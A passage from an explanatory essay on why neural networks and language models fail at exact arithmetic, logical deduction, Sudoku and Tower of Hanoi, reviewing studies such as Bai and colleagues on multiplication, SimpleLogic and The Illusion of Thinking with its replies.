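
Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained the same small transformer in two ways, one of which failed. The network had two layers, each with four attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Both versions learned from 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers and wrote their answers starting with the units digit, the same order in which carries are worked out.

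The first version was trained only on questions and answers. It got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole products. If the errors had been independent and equally likely in every digit, about 19% of products would have been correct. But the errors were concentrated in the middle digits, so nearly every answer contained at least one. The network learned the units, tens and ten-millions digits almost immediately and the hundreds digit later. It never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions, even after 60 passes through the data. A network with 12 layers failed in the same way.

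Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a state in which no small change to the weights reduces the penalty, although a much better state exists. A likely reason is that a partly correct calculation of a middle digit is hardly better than a guess. In the example above, the running total for the thousands is 85. A network that left out only 6 × 1 would get 79 and write 9 instead of 5. Including three of the four products in the column therefore makes the digit hardly more likely to be right, so the penalty barely falls as the network gets closer to the full calculation.

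The second version learned by implicit chain of thought, a method that gradually removes written steps from the training text. For 12 × 34, the early text includes the partial products 48 and 360 and their sum, 408. After each pass through the data, the training program removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the question and answer remained and the network had to do the intermediate work internally. It got all 1,000 test products right. By the statistical rule used earlier for the addition contest, this is still consistent with errors on up to about 240,000 of the 81 million possible products.

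The successful network stores small results and retrieves them later. In its first layer, each attention head attends mainly to one digit from each number, and the network stores information about their product at the current position. To write an answer digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the products required from the positions that hold them. For the hundreds digit of 6,789 × 4,321, the calculation requires 9 × 3, 8 × 2 and 7 × 1, along with enough of the earlier products to work out the carry. The connections form a tree, with pairs of digits at the ends of the branches.

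Two tests support this description. Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured how the scores for each answer digit changed. In the successful network, the scores for the middle digits responded to the inputs those digits depend on, but many of these links were missing in the failed network. They also tried to estimate each column's running total from the network's internal values with a linear formula, which worked much better on the successful network.

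They then repaired ordinary training without using any written steps, by adding a second penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · (average squared error in the running totals).

The second penalty has weight λ. During training, a linear formula attached to two attention heads predicts the running total for each column, and the penalty grows with the square of the error. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. This probably helps because the network now gets credit for partial progress. If the correct running total is 85, a prediction of 79 is penalized much less than a prediction of 43, even though the final digits 9 and 3 are equally wrong.

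The networks that learned to multiply had the same two-layer architecture as the one that failed, but were trained differently. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* is therefore misleading when it attributes the failure to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results. In both successful cases, the researchers supplied knowledge of the method during training, as written steps or as running totals. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their added penalty is specific to multiplication.

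Ordinary training can also do better than 1% under other conditions. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with two billion weights whose accuracy leveled off at 95%. Another team raised accuracy on five-digit by five-digit products from 0 to 99.9% through several changes, including reversing the order of the digits, adding layers and starting with short numbers.

### Networks that hold exact arithmetic

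Ordinary training does find a general method for modular addition, the clock arithmetic described above. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that added numbers on a clock with 113 positions. It trained on fewer than a third of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorized these pairs, but much later in training it began to answer the others correctly. The researchers found that it converted the numbers into angles and combined them using standard trigonometric identities. A computer can check all 12,769 pairs in moments, so a perfect score would establish that the network is exact on this task.

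*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) presents a network for multiplying binary numbers that has only 321 weights. The network is a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together by one learned rule, each using only its own value and those of its immediate neighbors. Each cell starts with the product of one bit from each number, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The values then move diagonally to one edge of the grid, where all the products that belong in the same column of the answer meet, and the carries travel along that edge.

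To multiply 5 by 7, the network starts from the binary forms 101 and 111. From the lowest place up, the columns sum to 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. Carrying turns these totals into 100011, which is 35 in binary.

The network trained for 15 seconds on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then got every test product right, up to numbers of 4,096 bits, whose products have more than 2,400 decimal digits. Wei tested only 50 pairs at each of the longer lengths, but the test is still demanding because multiplying two 4,096-bit numbers takes about 138 billion cell updates, all by the same small rule. As in the binary addition method described earlier, the network rounds its values after every update.

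Wei concludes that the long-range dependencies in multiplication are a "mirage", produced by writing the numbers in a line and giving them to a transformer. In the grid, each step involves only neighboring cells. But all the products of single bits are already in place before the network starts, and an extra input marks each value as odd or even. The training data also gave the correct next state of the grid at every step. The network had to learn only how to move values and carry, so its exactness again depends on structure supplied by a person. The transformers Wei tried on the same grid learned each single step perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

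Dziri and colleagues had already noted that transformers can in principle express multiplication. As with addition, the difficulty is in training, which often produces a method that works only for the common cases or the easy digits.

### Long products in 2026

*LLM Mental Math* (2025) is an informal test in which models multiply seven pairs of numbers, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, with five attempts at each. In May 2025, according to *are llms any good at mental math*, average accuracy across the models in the test was 96% on 12 × 12 and 10% on a product of two seven-digit numbers. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, while Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 30 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite 10.

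Perfect scores on nine-digit numbers are a big advance on 2023, but the test covered only seven products. Several of them use digits in a regular order, such as 1,234 × 5,678, and their answers may well appear on the web. Random numbers would make a better test. Newer models have come out since June 2026, but apparently no one has published their scores on long products.

Recognizing the numbers does not seem to be the main obstacle. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak gave models the same problems in numerals, number words, images and audio. The models could recognize the numbers accurately but still failed at exact multi-digit multiplication.

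The best recent evidence on much longer numbers is about addition, which is also the last stage of long multiplication. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2024 and 2025 random pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made errors noticeably often at 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The model either shifted one of the numbers sideways before adding or got the carry wrong where a column added up to 9 or 10, the boundary between carrying and not carrying.

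The shifts result partly from how developers cut numbers into tokens. GPT-5 receives long numbers in groups of three digits, with one or two digits left over if the length is not a multiple of three. It was noticeably more accurate when no digits were left over.

The carry errors were roughly independent of one another. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, a sum containing n such carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A typical 75-digit sum has about 15 borderline carries, so even an error rate of 1% per carry would make about one such sum in seven wrong. Real models did not fit the formula perfectly, and several were more accurate at the last borderline carry.

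Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one model in the study that could run code, usually wrote a short Python program to do the addition and was far more accurate than the other models. Python's whole numbers can be as long as memory allows, so the program handles carries correctly and would handle a long multiplication just as well. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't run code or copied the result incorrectly. A developer can prevent the copying errors by having ordinary software insert the program's output directly into the reply.

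The program also has to use the right number format. In the 2025 run of *LLM Mental Math*, the answer key for the nine-digit product was wrong, so no model seemed to solve it. JavaScript produced the key and rounded the correct answer, 121,932,631,112,635,269, because its default number format can't hold every whole number of that size.

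## Logic puzzles: learned shortcuts and exact solvers

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether a network could learn logical deduction from examples. They used very simple puzzles, which they called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle gives some facts about a person named Alice and some rules, then asks whether another statement about her follows. The adjectives used to describe her have no meaning beyond the rules, so general knowledge doesn't help.

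Suppose Alice is kind and brave. Under the rules, anyone kind and brave is calm, anyone calm is proud, and anyone proud and lazy is rich. An exact procedure called forward chaining solves every puzzle of this kind. It adds the conclusion of any rule whose conditions all hold, and repeats until nothing new appears. The first round adds that Alice is calm, and the second that she is proud. The third adds nothing, because no fact or rule establishes that she is lazy. "Alice is proud" is therefore true, with a proof two steps deep. "Alice is rich" counts as false, which here means only that no proof exists.

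A puzzle has 5 to 30 adjectives, up to 120 rules with one to three conditions each, and a reasoning depth of at most six steps. The researchers generated puzzles in two ways rather than drawing them uniformly at random, because more than 99.99% of uniformly drawn puzzles would have the maximum number of adjectives and rules. In the rule-first method, they drew facts and rules at random and worked out the answer by forward chaining. In the answer-first method, they decided at random which adjectives would be true of Alice, then drew facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle, but with different probabilities.

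They trained BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, on puzzles from each method and tested it on both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by reasoning depth. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
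| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

BERT must have been doing something other than forward chaining, because forward chaining works equally well on both kinds of puzzle. The first and third rows alone would wrongly suggest that BERT had learned to reason. Training on a mixture of the two kinds restored nearly perfect accuracy on both. But when the researchers changed the answer-first method slightly, so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2%. György and colleagues see the same pattern in leading AI systems, in which people have so far kept finding new failures of the same kind.

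BERT was large enough to do better, but as with addition and multiplication, training did not find the right weights. Zhang and colleagues proved, by working out suitable weights, that a BERT model with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic puzzle that needs at most n − 2 steps. The first layer sorts the text into facts, rules and query. Each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining, and the last also checks whether the query is now among the facts. They built this network with BERT's usual 12 layers, and it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps.

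### Counting the rules instead of using them

Adding a rule never invalidates an existing proof, so a statement is more likely to be true when a puzzle has more rules. Among rule-first puzzles, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A program that answered from the number of rules alone would easily beat random guessing.

This statistical shortcut follows from logic, so it will appear in almost any collection of puzzles unless someone deliberately removes it. More facts also make a statement more likely to be true, while longer rules make it less likely, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than one with a single condition. The strength of these links depends on how the puzzles were sampled, so a shortcut learned from one set fails on another.

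To test whether BERT relied on the rule count, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the rule-first set, in which half the puzzles at each rule count up to 80 were true. The original model's accuracy on six-step puzzles fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced set. A new model trained on the balanced set reached 68.1% on six-step answer-first puzzles, compared with 57.3% for the original model. The rule count therefore explains part of the failure, but much of it remains and may come from other shortcuts.

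Removing several cues at once quickly increases the number of puzzles researchers must draw. If a share p of a group of puzzles is true, balancing the group means discarding true puzzles until there are as many true as false. This leaves a share 2(1 − p) of the group, so researchers must draw 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many puzzles to end up with the same number. Of the rule-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so researchers must draw about 5.5 times as many. If the average rule length also falls in a certain narrow range, the share rises to 97.5% and the factor to 20. If the puzzles also have exactly 58 rules, the share is 99.1% and the factor is 56. These figures cover only one combination of three cues, and nobody has a complete list of cues.

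Benchmarks for large language models can have the same weakness. In *JustLogic* (2025), a model must judge whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a paragraph of premises. A crude program that answers "uncertain" whenever the statement does not appear in the paragraph, and otherwise goes by the wording of the negations, scores 71.8% without any deduction. A model with a similar score may therefore not be deducing anything either.

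Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, returned to SimpleLogic with a less demanding remedy. They edited puzzles to make nearly identical pairs with opposite answers, for example by removing a rule that a proof needs and adding a useless one with the same conclusion. This cut the correlation between rule count and answer from 0.28 to 0.02. They also found a cue that the original balancing had left in place. False puzzles tended to run out of new facts after only a few rounds of inference, so a shallow puzzle was more likely to be false.

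At the depths used in training, the edited pairs had almost no effect on the accuracy of direct answers when the network learned from answers alone, but raised it by about 7 percentage points when the network also learned from written proofs. With enough layers, direct answers became nearly as accurate as answers with a chain of thought, except on proofs deeper than any in training. For those, the network still needed the written steps. Even with better data and more layers, the result is still an approximation.

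### Unlearning an exact solution

Since suitable weights exist, a developer might set them by hand and then train the network further. In a talk, *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2024), Guy Van den Broeck, a member of the 2022 team, reported that when the network started with weights that carried out the exact algorithm, ordinary training made it unlearn the algorithm. He presented this as a preview on one slide, without figures, and said his group did not understand the cause.

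One possible reason is that training continues to adjust the weights of a network that already answers every puzzle correctly, because each answer given with 95% confidence still adds a small amount to the loss. If counting rules is an easy way to become more confident on common puzzles, training may add that shortcut even if the network then does worse on rare ones. This explanation would fit the result, but it needs to be tested with an experiment.

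Van den Broeck also doubted that larger transformers would help, because the model was already 99% accurate on its training distribution. Training does little to replace a shortcut that works on nearly every example. Vompa and Tammet's results suggest that he was too pessimistic about size, at least when the shortcuts have also been weakened.

### Solving a Sudoku exactly

Forward chaining never requires guessing, because a fact stays true once the procedure has added it. Sudoku is a harder problem, in which the player completes a partly filled 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once.

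An exact Sudoku solver keeps a list of the digits that could still go in each empty cell. If the cell's row already contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, its column contains 5 and 6, and its box contains 7 and 8, then the cell must be 9. If a box has only one cell that can hold a 5, the 5 goes there. Each new digit shortens the lists for other cells, which may determine more of them. This process is called constraint propagation, and it is enough to solve many newspaper puzzles.

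In harder puzzles, propagation stalls with at least two candidates left in every empty cell. The solver then picks a cell with few candidates, say 2 and 7, tries 2 and continues propagating. If another cell runs out of candidates, the 2 was wrong, so the solver undoes everything since the guess and enters 7 instead. The solver can make further guesses while testing an earlier one, and undoing failed guesses in this way is called backtracking.

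The method is sound, meaning that any grid it returns obeys all the rules. It discards a digit only after showing that the digit leads to a contradiction, so it is also complete, meaning that it finds a solution whenever there is one. Completeness can require a long search, since n nested choices between two digits allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, but on ordinary grids propagation eliminates nearly all of them. Tdoku, a free program from 2019, solves the hardest known puzzles in about 42 millionths of a second.

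### Networks that learn to fill the grid

In *Position*, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) use Sudoku to argue that networks need symbolic help wherever strict rules apply, answers are easy to check and mistakes are serious. Their starkest example is SATNet, a network from 2019 that learns a softened version of the rules. It solved 98.3% of test puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, like those in its training data, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34, even though the rules of Sudoku were the same.

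A newer network, AKOrN, solved 89.5% of the puzzles with fewer given digits after training on the easier kind. It made 4,096 attempts at each puzzle, with 128 internal steps per attempt, and chose among the results by a kind of vote. Another network, ConsFormer, gained only about 12 percentage points when its developers raised the number of iterations from 2,000 to 10,000.

Kong and colleagues estimate that AKOrN uses more than 100 million times as much computation as Tdoku. The ratio is that high only if each of the 128 steps in every attempt takes about 10 milliseconds, their figure for neural inference. If a whole attempt takes 10 milliseconds, the 4,096 attempts take 41 seconds, or about a million times Tdoku's 42 microseconds. In both cases, the exact program uses far less computation and makes no errors.

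They also say that a purely neural system would prove them wrong if its error rate were below 1% on a preregistered benchmark that differs from its training data. The system may not use a solver or checker, and its designers may not build in the rules. Two papers from November 2026 come close to meeting these conditions.

The first, *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), presents a network with 105,000 weights that applies the same small computation repeatedly. On puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits, it solved 85.7% with one view of each puzzle and 99.3% with 1,024 views, choosing among the results without using the rules of Sudoku. But the network had trained on 180,000 puzzles of the same kind, so the test did not involve the change in distribution that had made SATNet fail.

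Repetition seems to be important to such results. A plain transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can make only a fixed number of successive deductions before it answers. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared several networks on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles. With the same training procedure, a plain transformer completely solved almost none of them, while a recurrent version, which feeds its output back in for another round, solved 51.4%.

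The second November paper, *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), describes a network that learns the rules of Sudoku by counting. From 1,000 solved grids, it identifies what is always true, such as a given row containing exactly one 5, and what never occurs, such as a 5 in two cells of the same column. Each of the nine digits appears exactly once in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, which gives 243 regularities. Each digit is also barred from filling both cells in any of the 810 pairs that share a row, column or box, which gives 7,290 prohibitions. The network found exactly these rules and then solved all 1,000 puzzles in a sample from Sudoku-Extreme. It took a median of 104 milliseconds per puzzle, about 2,500 times as long as Tdoku needs for the hardest ones.

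Counting works here because solved grids quickly refute false rules. Two cells that share no row, column or box both hold a 5 in at least one random grid in 81, on average, so a thousand grids will very probably include a counterexample to every false prohibition. Random pairs of 32-bit numbers, by contrast, are rarely equal, so they rarely expose a comparison rule that mishandles ties. This network is the best candidate so far for meeting the challenge from Kong and colleagues, but it succeeds by extracting explicit rules and searching for a grid that obeys them, which makes it much more like Tdoku than SATNet.

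A learned Sudoku solver may also work on only one size of grid. According to *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), earlier recurrent networks trained on 9 × 9 grids cannot accept a 16 × 16 grid, because it contains symbols that were not in their training data. The paper's network can accept the larger grid because its design treats all symbols alike. To run an exact solver on a larger grid, the programmer only has to change the grid size.

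### What a checker can certify

A certificate is evidence, supplied with an answer, that lets a simple program confirm the answer is correct. A filled Sudoku grid is its own certificate, because a program can confirm in less than a microsecond that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the given digits are unchanged.

Kong and colleagues claim that more computation raises a network's average accuracy without producing a certificate that a given answer is correct. Even if a network is right 99.9% of the time, its user cannot tell from the network alone whether a particular grid is wrong. Votes and confidence scores do not solve this, because they come from the same fitted function as the grid.

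But the claim holds only because their definition of a purely neural system excludes a checker. With a checker, extra computation does produce certified answers. Suppose each attempt at a puzzle has a 5% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the checker will identify it. Real attempts are less independent, since a network that fails on a hard puzzle once will often fail on it again. Still, replacing the vote with a checker could have raised AKOrN's score but not lowered it. Any correct grid the vote picked was among the 4,096, so the checker would have found it too.

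A learned guesser with a checker is therefore sound, since it never accepts a wrong grid, but incomplete, since it may run out of attempts before finding a correct one. Kong and colleagues make it complete by adding an exact solver that runs when the network's proposals fail. The combined system returns only correct answers, even if the network guesses badly.

For plain Sudoku, though, it would be quicker to skip the network and send every puzzle to Tdoku. By their own figures, a single neural guess takes about 240 times as long as Tdoku needs for the hardest puzzles. The arrangement makes more sense when exact search is slow, as in planning a delivery route with 100 stops, each with its own time window. Kong and colleagues cite neural methods that broke at least one restriction on 38% of such routes, and a newer one that repairs its routes in up to ten rounds and fails on only 0.03%. A checker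 can identify the remaining failures, even if no exact solver could replace them in time. However, it certifies only that a route obeys the restrictions, and certifying that no shorter route exists is much harder.

A network is also useful when the puzzle is a photograph. In the NeurASP system, a network reads the digits and a symbolic solver fills the grid. The network needed 25 training examples, compared with 216,000 for an earlier network that also had to learn the rules. But if the network misreads a 1 as a 7, the solver may return a valid solution to the wrong puzzle, and the checker will accept it.

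### When there is no solution

Some puzzles have no solution, but a network that guesses answers for a checker to test can never prove this. After 4,096 failed attempts, the puzzle may be impossible or the network may just be bad at it. Further failures make it more plausible that the puzzle is impossible, but they don't prove it.

A completed grid of 81 digits is enough to prove that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, but a proof that none exists must rule out every grid, so it is usually longer. Occasionally it is short, as when an empty cell's row, column and box together already contain all nine digits. Otherwise, the solver can output a record of each guess and the contradiction it led to. A checker can replay the record to confirm that every branch fails and that none is missing. If the search had 1 million branches, the record may have 1 million parts.

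Proving that a puzzle has no solution can take far more space than writing down a solution. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same color. This is possible for a limit of 7,824, and the list of colors that proves it fits in less than a kilobyte. For 7,825 it is impossible, and their solver's proof took up about 200 terabytes. Shorter proofs may exist for particular problems, but most computer scientists believe that if grids can be of any size, some unsolvable puzzles have no short proof that they are unsolvable.

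The same asymmetry affects solvable puzzles. A proper Sudoku has exactly one solution, but finding a correct grid does not prove that it is the only one. To confirm that, a puzzle editor needs a complete search, even if a network found the first solution instantly.

### Learning to compute forward, failing to search

A developer might hope to train a language model on the records of a solver's search if every step can be written down. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (June 2026), the independent researcher Patel tested this with nine kinds of puzzle. Patel wrote exact or nearly exact solvers for several of them, programmed the solvers to describe their steps in words, and trained Nemotron-3-Nano, a language model with 30 billion weights, on those descriptions.

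Forward procedures, in which each step follows from what is already written, transferred well. The model scored at least 99% on writing Roman numerals, converting units, calculating the distance an object falls, and decoding a substitution cipher with a small vocabulary. The transformer in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that extended its method from 4 steps to 11 also worked forward, following a chain link by link. Although its training rewarded only correct final answers, it learned the efficient method rather than much slower ones that would also have solved the task.

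Cryptarithms are sums in which symbols replace the digits. In Patel's version, a symbol also replaces the operation, and some of the numbers are written backward. Ten symbols can stand for ten digits in 3,628,800 ways, and no single sum is enough to identify the right one, so the solver must try assignments, test them against all the examples and backtrack. The solver answered 71% of these puzzles, and about a quarter did not have enough clues to determine the answer. The trained model answered between 1% and 7% across 11 styles of written search. Training it by trial and error with a checker, or on its own successful attempts, did not help.

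The model's arithmetic was nearly always right, but it had learned to imitate the form of an elimination step without learning when to eliminate. In its most common type of elimination step, it worked out the last digits of several products, compared them with a target and decided whether to drop a possibility. The calculations were correct every time, but the decision followed from them only 35% of the time. In one case the model wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, the digit it needed, and then concluded on the same line that nothing matched.

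When Patel revealed the key showing which digit each symbol stood for, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%. Revealing half of the key made little difference. He concludes that this kind of search has no left-to-right derivation for a model to imitate that doesn't rely on knowing the answer, because the person or program writing the steps already knows which guess will work. But revealing the key also removes most of the puzzle, so the experiment is good evidence that search was the hard part and weaker evidence that no training could teach it.

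Another of Patel's tasks suggests that models can learn some searches. The model had to find the hidden rule that turned one string of eight bits into another. With explanations Patel wrote himself, its accuracy stayed at about 5%. Training it on its own successful attempts raised that to 68%, compared with 99% for his program. The model's own searches were short and recorded choices it had actually made.

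The puzzles came from a public competition. The winner got around the cryptarithm problem by having the model memorize a catalog of 4,205 entries that listed possible solutions for each pattern of symbols. The model then worked forward, recalling the candidates and checking them one by one. The winning submission scored 92% over all nine tasks, against 85% for the median team. The method works because the puzzles are small enough for someone to do the searching in advance.

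### Reasoning models against classical solvers

Large language models have often done badly on puzzles that require search. György and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 solved 0.6% of travel planning problems. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that all the large reasoning models in its comparison, including the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1, scored 0% on Sudoku-Extreme. Kong and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 33% of Sudoku-Bench's challenge set. Many of those puzzles add unusual rules to ordinary Sudoku, so Tdoku could not solve them until a programmer had encoded the rules.

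Patel gave 20 cryptarithms to two larger models without training them, and allowed about 7,700 tokens per puzzle. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved one, and Nemotron-Super, with 120 billion weights, reached the limit on all 20. That limit is small for a search that a model must write out. With more tokens, a model could write down its failed guesses and refer back to them.

Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are probably a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. Those newer models do not seem to have public results on the same puzzles. In three years, models progressed from multiplying three-digit numbers to multiplying nine-digit numbers, and their ability to search may have improved as much.

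A language model can also translate a puzzle into input for a solver and let the solver search for the answer. Kong and colleagues describe three ways this goes wrong. The model may invent an answer without calling the solver, state the puzzle incorrectly, or replace the solver's correct result with its own. As with arithmetic, ordinary software can prevent the first and third errors by always running the solver and passing on its output. It cannot prevent the model from misstating the puzzle, because the solver has no access to the puzzle the user meant.

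## Tower of Hanoi: small errors over many steps

A cryptarithm is hard because the solver has to guess and backtrack, but in the Tower of Hanoi a short rule gives every move. The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start stacked by size on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, taking one disk at a time from the top of a stack and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

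The standard solution is recursive, meaning that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller versions of it. It moves n disks by moving the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the n − 1 disks on top of it. With three disks, this takes 3 moves to clear the two smaller ones, 1 to move the largest and 3 to move the smaller ones on top of it, for a total of 7. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(1) = 1 and M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk cannot move until all the others are together on one peg. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

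A program of about ten lines makes all these moves correctly. A language model that writes them out one at a time has some chance of error at each move, so the puzzle tests how long the model can follow a learned procedure without a mistake.

### How errors compound

The step error rate, q, is the probability that one step of a long procedure is wrong. If it is the same at every step, the chance of getting through s steps without a mistake is

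P = (1 − q)ˢ.

If the error rate per move, q, is 0.1%, a system completes all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle correctly with probability 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. Twenty disks require 1,048,575 moves, so a 50% chance of solving the puzzle without an error requires q to be about ln 2 / 1,048,575, or roughly 7 errors in ten million moves.

| Step error rate | 5 disks (31 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 20 disks (1,048,575 moves) |
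|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 73% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 36% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 90% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 35% |

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this arithmetic to argue that language models are "doomed" because they produce their answers one token at a time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) illustrates the argument with a 1% error rate per token, at which only about 37% of 100-token answers are correct, and the share falls as answers get longer. The argument assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them.

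Whether or not errors are independent, the chance of a perfect run is the product of each step's chance of being right, given that all the earlier steps were right. If those chances all stay below some fixed value under 1, the product shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. But many tokens have almost no chance of being wrong, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that errors concentrate on a small share of key tokens. If only 10 of the 100 tokens could realistically go wrong, each with a 1% chance, about 90% of answers would be right.

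Models can also go back and redo a bad step in their written reasoning before it affects the answer. They can't correct a list of Hanoi moves this way once they have started writing the final version, so the puzzle fits LeCun's assumptions unusually well.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a test of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The team used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules, and wrote simulators to check every move. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, swapping red and blue checkers along a row, getting pairs of people across a river in a small boat, and restacking blocks. The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, compared DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model it came from, and also tested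 OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

Claude with extended reasoning was nearly perfect on five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy was close to zero a little beyond that. On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better with fewer tokens. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were well below their token limit.

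A constant error rate per move cannot explain these results. With a constant rate, the first mistake would come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks, but Claude got past move 100 with ten disks and sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve. Random token selection was not the main cause either, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when the researchers made it always choose the most probable token.

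Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive algorithm into the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics objected that the models already knew this famous algorithm, so supplying it added nothing. Shojaee and colleagues replied that supplying an algorithm didn't help with the less familiar checkers puzzle either. But their pseudocode for that puzzle tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to search. The Hanoi experiment is better evidence that models have trouble executing an algorithm, though even there the recursive form makes the model keep track of many unfinished subtasks at once.

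### The replies

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. In it, Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing and raised three objections, some much stronger than others.

One objection concerned output limits. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for twelve disks but not thirteen. Models had also stopped partway through with a remark that the full list would be too long. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before they reached the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early. Stopping early does not explain the wrong moves the simulators found near the beginning. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023. Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than twelve disks from their revised paper, and the collapse remained.

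Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, and it still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

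Lawsen was right that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so the original paper had marked models down for failing to solve impossible versions. The revised version leaves those sizes out and reports failures at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. The puzzle's difficulty therefore seems to come from the search it requires and to have little to do with the number of moves.

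Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for fifteen disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for reliable statistics, but the result is plausible because the algorithm is short and well known. Shojaee and colleagues answer that letting a model use tools would reveal nothing about its own reasoning. That is a fair reason to forbid tools in an experiment, but a program is the better choice for someone who needs the moves.

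Gary Marcus welcomed the Apple paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, but conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He answered that people invented computers to do large, tedious calculations reliably.

The Hanoi result supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The reasoning models of early 2025 could not write out a few hundred moves of a known procedure without a mistake, even when they were given the algorithm and had more than enough room for the output. This does not show that they could not reason, since they could write a correct program for solving the puzzle. Tests of a handful of models were also too little evidence for the paper's talk of fundamental barriers.

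### Long runs of easy steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that gives each five-letter word in it a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives a word and must add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −40, the total goes from 0 to 12 to −28.

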